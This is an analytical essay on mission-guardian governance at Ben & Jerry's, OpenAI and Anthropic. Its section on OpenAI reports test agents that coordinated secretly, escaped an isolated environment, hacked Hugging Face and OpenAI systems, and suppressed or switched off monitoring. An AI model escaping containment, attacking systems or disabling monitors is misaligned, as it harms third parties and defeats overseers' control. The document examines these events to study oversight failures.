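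On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that it had not approved this statement and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

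Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their mandate. The agreement's list of social priorities included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows, and the mission statement called the mission "nonpartisan". But van den Hoek quotes passages from the same statement that commit the company to eliminating injustice internationally and to supporting "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". A director could have cited either part in good faith. No court has decided which reading is right, and the duty is so broad that it's hard to see how one would.

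Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within days. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Both figures overstate what the directors cost investors, because Unilever had also just published disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its margins. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of the shares. Fried and Reiter also count the departure of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite for it doesn't mention Ben & Jerry's. It mentions a "debacle" over the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

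Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Before the directors acted, he had needed the company's consent to renew his license. The settlement let him sell the ice cream anywhere in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

The directors voted 5–2 to sue Unilever for breaking the 2000 agreement. A federal judge denied an injunction because the harm they claimed was too speculative. They then added a complaint that Unilever had stopped paying them. If true, this shows how vulnerable a mission's guardians are when their opponent controls their pay. In the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors sued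 again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had not kept its promises.

The directors' right to choose their successors has proved weaker than it seemed to Van den Hoek, who in 2025 still judged it "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, much more so than the contractual promises. Late that year, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board. In early 2026, the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge these changes.

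### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had much more power on paper. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to develop AI for humanity's benefit without having to earn a financial return. When donations proved too small, the nonprofit created a subsidiary in 2019 that could sell equity with capped returns. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary and chose their own successors. Microsoft came to own 49 per cent of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. OpenAI told investors that the mission took precedence over profit and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

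In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

At noon on Friday, November 17, every director except Brockman joined a video call with Altman and told him they were removing him as chief executive and director. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman left in protest. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did investors led by the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,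 told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to run a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

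The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and all the directors who had removed him left the board except D'Angelo. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies. Gioino points out that neither gave their new company guardians of this kind.

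### What OpenAI's directors knew and wanted

The directors said in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They did not mention safety. According to later press reports, they learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Other reports say that they worried Altman was commercialising products too fast, and that he had quarrelled with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

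The directors' accounts of their purpose vary in emphasis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), quotes one former director as saying that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". This is hard to reconcile with the remark that the company's destruction might serve the mission, unless the directors saw collapse as a risk worth taking but did not expect it. Sutskever's change of mind suggests that he, at least, had not expected it.

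Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18. But he was suing over an alleged betrayal of the nonprofit's mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

How to judge the outcome depends on the directors' motive. If they thought Altman was releasing products recklessly, they failed completely, because he stayed and they left. If they mainly thought he was hiding things from them, they had already lost much of their ability to protect the public, since a board can't assess the risks of a major release beforehand if it only learns of it afterwards. They would still have failed, but they would have had less to lose, because OpenAI was not safe and well supervised to begin with.

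### The case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little. Investors can withhold money, partners can withhold computing power, and founders and staff can leave, so the guardians gradually give way. But nobody can write an incentive contract for benefiting humanity, so a company can't reward its guardians for doing it well. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, nothing corrects one who misjudges the situation or confuses a personal cause with the mission. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" and use "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm both investors and the mission.

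Fried and Reiter anticipate the objection that foundations and trusts have run large companies successfully for decades. A charitable trust controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. But the Hershey trust needs dividends to pay for a school, and the Danish foundation needs them to pay for medical research, so both have roughly the same interests as other shareholders. Patagonia, the clothing company, has a mission that could conflict with profit, but it has no outside investors. Anthropic has outside investors, but a large enough majority of them can abolish its trust, and they expect this power to make the trust's guardians more cautious.

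After Fried and Reiter set these companies aside, two cases remain. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its open break with Unilever, and OpenAI's subsidiary went nearly five before the board removed Altman. Together, that is two crises in about 26 years. If such crises occur at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one every five years to one a century. An investor would price shares very differently at the two ends of that range. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have few cases, and they do not claim that guardians always fail.

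Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not identify the dispute or the side that called him. Court filings and press reports support the sequence of events, so the disclosure matters more for the paper's judgments, such as its claim that Israel lay outside Ben & Jerry's mission. Fried and Reiter also judge that the directors extracted the almond money through "hold-up power", whereas the directors could call it a partial success.

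The argument is most convincing about money. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors, and they are probably right. An ordinary subsidiary would have renewed a profitable licence. If Microsoft had held 49 per cent of an ordinary company, it would almost certainly have had its own directors on the board, who would have heard about the plan to remove Altman and either stopped it or prepared a successor.

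A board that can't override investors won't cause this kind of public crisis by trying to, but that doesn't make the developer safe. If the board approves a risky release that a stronger one would have stopped, outsiders may not notice unless the release does harm. Comparing boards by their public failures will therefore make weak boards look better than they are.

Investors' losses also count for less when the possible harm is very large. The hypothetical model in the first section had a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Guardians who reduced that chance to 0.9 per cent would save society an expected $10 billion, about as much as Unilever's shareholders lost in July 2021. A loss of that size is hard to justify at an ice cream company. Fried and Reiter recognise this difference and say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society on balance.

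The evidence that OpenAI became less safe is also weaker than the evidence that investors nearly lost everything. Altman stayed, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that "senior safety-focused talent" had also left. Those departures could have weakened OpenAI's safety work, but some of the researchers might have left anyway, and they took their skills and convictions to other companies. None of this compares how OpenAI handled risk before and after November 2023. Fried and Reiter write only that the company "may well" have become less safe.

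### The case that staff with shares do the damage

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a different cause, amoral drift. The economists Oliver Hart, a co-author of the prison model, and Luigi Zingales coined the term for a kind of mission drift in publicly traded companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the result, so she feels little responsibility for the pollution and accepts the offer. The directors foresee this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep their jobs, so the company can end up polluting even if every shareholder would prefer that it didn't.

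Founders can guard against this by taking power away from shareholders. OpenAI's founders did so, but according to the chapter, they guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity because, like most start-ups, it could not afford to pay them entirely in cash. It also gave Microsoft equity in return for money and computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". They want profits as much as any shareholder does, but they can also stop the company from working by withdrawing their labor or computing power, whereas an outside shareholder who dislikes a decision can only complain or sell.

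OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in November 2023. Outside investors were backing out of deals to buy their shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Three months after Altman's return, Thrive Capital bought shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million. Signing the letter carried almost no risk for employees, since Microsoft had promised them all jobs, and it might preserve the value of their shares.

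This pressure differs from the one in the economists' models of pay. One engineer barely affects the share price, but 700 who threaten to leave together can destroy the company, and their shares then give them all the same reason to want the board to back down. A researcher whose equity vests in three years may also have sold it long before anyone learns whether the system she helped build was dangerous.

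The chapter calls the employees "profit-driven", but its evidence is how much money they had at stake, which does not show why they signed the letter. Many may have trusted Altman, feared the loss of colleagues or wanted a better explanation than the board had given them. The chapter also argues that employees who live on salaries prefer a stable employer to a risky one. Removing a popular chief executive without warning threatens stability, so salaried staff might have signed even without equity. Comparing employees with large and small holdings would help, but about nine in ten signed, so there are few refusals to study.

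Equity probably matters more for ordinary decisions, when no emergency unites the staff. Over months and years, people whose wealth depends on growth may press for earlier releases and resist long delays. We can learn little about that pressure from the events of November 2023, although they did show later directors what the staff could do.

### Power on paper and power in practice

The two accounts are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether guardians are too strong or too weak. In both companies, the guardians had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to get the outcome they wanted. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could refuse to renew a licence, but they couldn't stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make 700 people keep working for his replacement or find another supplier on Microsoft's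 scale in a weekend. Fried and Reiter allow that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests why such misjudgments happen. OpenAI's board was far removed from the staff's daily work and had no ordinary shareholders to answer to, so it may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react. Insulation from investors protects guardians from pressure, but it can also cut them off from information they need. Greater legal authority would not fix this. As Gadinis (2026) tells his law students, a company's legal form gives its directors more freedom but "supplies no direction".

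A better-informed board might have used the same authority more successfully. Before acting, it could have lined up a permanent successor, documented its complaints, spoken to senior staff and asked Microsoft for assurances. Some of those steps might have alerted Altman and let him organise against the directors first, so preparing was also risky. Poor preparation is a different fault from excessive power, and the two cases are not enough to determine which mattered more.

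Even careful guardians can give the public only limited protection if rivals without guardians take up the profitable work their company abandons, as Fried and Reiter expect. The company's own engineers can also take that work elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to act as the board did in 2023 anytime soon, even though the 2025 restructuring left the guardians in control. The new directors know how the staff responded then, and OpenAI presumably chose them partly because they would behave differently. They also control a foundation that grows richer as the company does. Fried and Reiter think these directors may well let profit or growth prevail over the mission, as the usual critics predict. If they do, the 2023 board's overreach will have contributed to the weaker oversight that followed.

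## OpenAI under its agreement with California and Delaware, 2025–2026

OpenAI's directors could not restructure the company on their own in 2025, because state attorneys general protect the assets of charities. The attorneys general with jurisdiction were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI operates. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers.

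OpenAI's first plan, published that December, would have made the nonprofit a grantmaker with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. Jennings and Bonta pressed the company to leave the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. The next day, Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring, on nearly the same conditions as California's. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized".

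### The profit cap and the powers that went with it

From 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of the money they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The restructuring abolished the cap. This will affect payouts only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, but it already affects which risks investors want the company to take. In an invented example, an investor has put in $1 billion under a cap of 50 times, and the company can follow one of two plans. The cautious plan is certain to make the stake worth $50 billion. The reckless plan has a 40 per cent chance of making it worth $200 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. Under the cap, the reckless plan's expected value to the investor is 40 per cent of $50 billion, or $20 billion, so the investor prefers the cautious plan. Without the cap, it is $80 billion, so the investor prefers the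 reckless plan.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this with the nonprofit's earlier claim to about 2 per cent of the equity and all profits above the cap. The coalition considers the exchange a loss for the public unless the new stake is worth about as much as the old claim, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to compare them.

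OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 17 per cent a year, so the directors need not worry about the deadline yet. It would matter much more if the shares were at nine times their starting value in the fourteenth year.

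For now, the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares probably have more influence. They were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a decision that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it said it expected to spend on its programmes over a year.

The nonprofit also lost some of its claim on the technology. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most work. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it. The licence no longer excludes AGI, and the Foundation can now influence what happens to AGI only through its powers over directors and safety.

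Those powers are narrower than they were. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission has to come first only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for excluding lobbying, since a company could be careful with every release while spending heavily to defeat a safety law.

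The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, but stockholders can now remove them too, by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26 per cent holding against a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to be voted in favour. If new share issues cut its holding to 15 per cent, about 78 per cent would be enough. Investors could then remove a director they found too cautious, but they could not choose the replacement.

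### What the memorandum asks of directors

Of the 28 clauses in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), clause 8 changes the directors' duties the most. Most PBC boards have to balance several interests, but when safety or security is at stake, clause 8 requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anyone else's. They therefore cannot defend a hasty release by pointing to the revenue it would bring.

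A director can still defend moving quickly by pointing to the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If she believes that people will be better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before a less careful rival, then moving quickly serves the mission, and so does earning revenue to pay for computing power. An enforcer would have to prove that she was motivated by the share price instead, which would be difficult because few directors will let the minutes record such a motive.

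Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI still mentions safety when it describes the mission online, and Delaware's announcement says the mission includes safe development. The omission probably matters less than Ebrahim suggests, because clause 8 mentions safety and applies whatever the mission statement says.

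More important, no public document defines a "safety and security issue". A decision to release a model surely qualifies, and clause 8 covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. But the directors might treat a launch date or the number of people assigned to monitor tests as a business matter, and weigh profit as usual.

Clauses 9 to 11 set out the powers of the Foundation board's safety committee, which oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. A contract gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, which stops managers from avoiding the committee by setting lenient thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors,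 including anything further they receive about safety.

These clauses work better for overseeing releases than internal experiments. A release is public and has a date, so the committee can insist on reviewing it first. The power to require "mitigation measures" looks broad enough to stop an internal test too, but the committee can use it only if somebody reports the danger. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority.

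Under clause 13, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation is much better protected than the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who complained that Unilever had stopped paying them. But a request for more staff would come mainly from people who also sit on the company's board, which would have to provide the staff.

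Clause 14 was meant to reduce that overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. This training may help a director notice a conflict, but does not remove it.

Other clauses help outsiders oversee OpenAI. At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report demonstrating progress toward the mission (clause 17), whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information (clause 18). The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission, a reduction in its own powers or a move out of California (clause 19). Bonta can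 hire experts to study most such proposals at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not let him veto them, but the notice period would give him time to ask a court to block them.

The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. No other commitment addresses the danger of a race so directly. According to Not For Private Gain, though, the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

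### What California gains from enforcement

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could order OpenAI to publish a late report, but it is less clear what a judge would do if the board had given too much weight to financial interests.

California also has economic reasons to keep OpenAI content, and an attorney general who drove the company to Texas would have to justify the loss. The memorandum opens by describing the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first clause keeps the headquarters there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, an August report put the industry's venture funding in California at $366 billion for 2026. About half of this had links to OpenAI and Anthropic,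 and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

Bonta holds elected office, however, and voters who fear AI may reward him for confronting its developers. His incentive to act is therefore probably strong after a scandal but weak while nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is when accidents have to be prevented.

### A committee of part-time directors

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore has more evidence that it has used its powers than most boards do, and Not For Private Gain found this encouraging.

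In his testimony, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, when, for how long or why. The committee was already working in 2024, so some of the delays may predate the memorandum. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that cost the company little. Blocking the release of a profitable model for six months would be much stronger evidence of the committee's influence, but no such case is publicly known.

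The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have staff. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and brought in people to run its grant programmes. It still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

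The Foundation could afford to fill the gap. Twenty experts at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2 per cent of the $1 billion it planned to spend. Under clause 13, it could also ask the PBC to lend it experts for free, but they would normally expect to return to jobs under the managers they had been checking. Unless the committee has help that OpenAI has not mentioned, it depends on the company's staff both to run the tests and to explain the results.

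The directors' other roles and investments also create possible conflicts of interest. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. David Vélez and Robin Vince, bank executives who joined both boards in July, run companies that are important OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, adds that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. It also reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that two directors, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras.

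None of this proves that a director put private interests first. Experienced directors often have such connections, and banks that use OpenAI's products have reason to want those products to be secure. But a long pause would probably lead OpenAI to buy fewer chips, so a director with shares in a chip maker may lose money even if he owns no OpenAI stock. Clause 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide which directors have outside interests that could compromise their judgment.

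### Why testing continued before the July attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from what was supposed to be an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

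Not For Private Gain reconstructs what OpenAI's staff knew, relying mainly on the company's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers and news coverage.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents working on separate tasks were using an improvised message board | A team noticed, but did not understand what it meant |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity came from a hacking evaluation | Responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
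| July 4 | Agents had crashed an internal server | Staff repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board |
| July 7 | The repair was in place | Staff resumed the hacking evaluations |
| Mid-July | Apparently nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the police, and disclosed the attack publicly on July 16 |
| July 21 | OpenAI's own models were responsible | The company announced it |

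OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. It had said publicly that monitoring models used internally was important, but has acknowledged that its system for reading the agents' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Staff had several possible reasons to carry on. Each warning looked like an ordinary technical fault, and engineers usually repair a crashed server and go back to work. The evaluation was itself safety work, meant to find out how dangerous the model had become, so anyone who wanted to stop it would have had to argue that the test was too risky to run. The people who saw the message board in May also may not have been the ones who dealt with the server in July.

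Commercial pressure may have contributed too. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later called the first half of the year "pretty rough". At the start of 2026, Anthropic received about three-quarters of what a large sample of companies spent on its and OpenAI's tools. OpenAI needed a better model quickly, and halting testing would have delayed it. But nobody has produced a message in which a manager refuses to stop the evaluation because of the schedule, so it remains an inference that this pressure affected the decision.

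*OpenAI Report Card* blames a longer decline and says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since it restructured. But its fuller account spreads the closures over about two years, and OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the agreement. The other two closed under the agreement, including the team responsible for preparing for dangerous capabilities, which the report says OpenAI dissolved shortly before the attack. The company's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

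The memorandum had little influence on the crucial decisions because engineers and incident responders made them, and it binds only directors. A responder who decides on a Saturday whether to let an evaluation continue owes no duty to humanity under clause 8, and the directors can apply the clause only to questions that reach them. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the message board, the warning in June or the server crash. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger, and if it didn't know, it couldn't use its approval right when that right was most needed. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

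Nothing in the record from May to July suggests that the agreement made OpenAI more careful than an ordinary company, which is what its defenders have to show. An ordinary company might well have made the same mistakes, and models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Pauses after the attack

OpenAI became more cautious after July. In August it paused some training and evaluation as Astra, its next major model, approached a level of hacking ability for which the company's safety framework did not yet specify safeguards. On August 18 it promised to adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

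According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that pausing the training of its best models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is believable, because OpenAI had both customers and funding at stake. Its coding tools had finally begun to win business customers in the third quarter, and a September analysis found that companies were splitting their spending about equally between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had also sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but had raised less than half that amount, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

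The economic models predict that safety effort will shrink when money is short or speed is especially valuable. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against that prediction than they seem, because caution also had commercial value by then. Its agents had broken into another company, investigators were asking questions, and large customers wanted assurance that OpenAI could control its products. Another attack could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of training, so an ordinary company with competent legal advice might also have paused.

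If the Safety and Security Committee ordered a pause that managers opposed, that pause can be attributed to the memorandum. But it is unclear who made the decisions, because OpenAI did not credit the committee when it announced the pauses. The company also has not said how much they cost.

OpenAI published an essay on November 30 arguing for shared limits on how capable AI may become before adequate safeguards are in place. The company complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Clause 8 cannot solve the problem of pausing alone, because even a board that ignores profit has to ask whether a pause will make the public safer if other developers keep going.

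The Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano to its board on September 9. He does not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject and worked on AI safety for the government. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said the appointment would strengthen the Safety and Security Committee's work.

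*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and says it may have been a public-relations move, because it came during an outcry and about six weeks before the deadline in clause 14. The timing is suspicious, but it has no bearing on how he will behave. Few directors anywhere could question the company's researchers as closely. Still, he and Kolter are the only two of the eleven members who do not serve on both boards, so they can raise an alarm but cannot outvote the rest.

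### The missing report and California's lawsuit

The first annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, when the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance, and none seems to have appeared since. The coalition wants the report to explain what counts as a safety issue, what the committee learned before the July attack, how often the committee has delayed a release and what staff it has. It also wants confirmation that the Foundation will keep its powers after a stock-market listing. Clause 17 doesn't specifically require any of this, so a promotional account of medical grants might satisfy it.

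Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for answers the public could not compel. On November 16 he sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law, in part by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community or a large number of people. To decide the nuisance claim, a court may have to weigh the harm from unsafe testing against its social value.

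According to the complaint, the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state alleges that the company instead supplied blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 came from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks.

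If OpenAI withheld information as alleged, clause 18 seems to have failed once the information could expose the company to a lawsuit, though it may have worked well enough for routine business. The memorandum provided for regular meetings and timely information, yet by November 2026 the state had resorted to a subpoena and was accusing OpenAI of stonewalling it.

Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. He also wants it to return money gained through unfair competition, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of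 people OpenAI misled. The order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because it could change how the company runs its tests.

Both claims rest on laws that apply to every business in California. Bonta had a signed agreement under which OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety, but he did not allege a breach of it. His reasons are not public, but difficulty of proof is a plausible one. Proving a breach of clause 8 would require evidence of what the directors considered, and they may never have considered the tests at all. To show that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its published assurances with what happened. Google, Meta or an ordinary start-up could face the same two claims if its agents had done the same things. Federal investigators are also relying on general consumer-protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission used in October to demand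 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. If other developers do have the same problem, OpenAI may look less reckless, but its charter also seems to have given the public little extra protection.

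The state's complaint draws partly on two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company disclosed that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company had promised in September to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. Its lawyers may now advise it to publish less. A court order requiring disclosure would reduce that incentive by making silence legally risky too.

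OpenAI has not had to answer the allegations in court, and no judge has ruled on them. On November 22, Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

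## Anthropic's benefit trust, safety policy and stock-market listing

Anthropic designed its own safeguards, whereas California and Delaware had to bargain with OpenAI for its current ones. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and left because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. They incorporated Anthropic as a public benefit corporation but then decided that this was not enough. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. In 2023 the company created a trust of five people with no financial stake in it and gave the trust the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was an early trustee.

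### Who elects the directors

The trust began with one of five board seats, according to a spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It now elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, divides votes and profits among five classes of stock.

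| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share; together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters, including elections for seats the trust does not fill | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
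| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide any general stockholder vote and fill the three board seats that the trust does not control, although the seven together own only about a tenth of the company.

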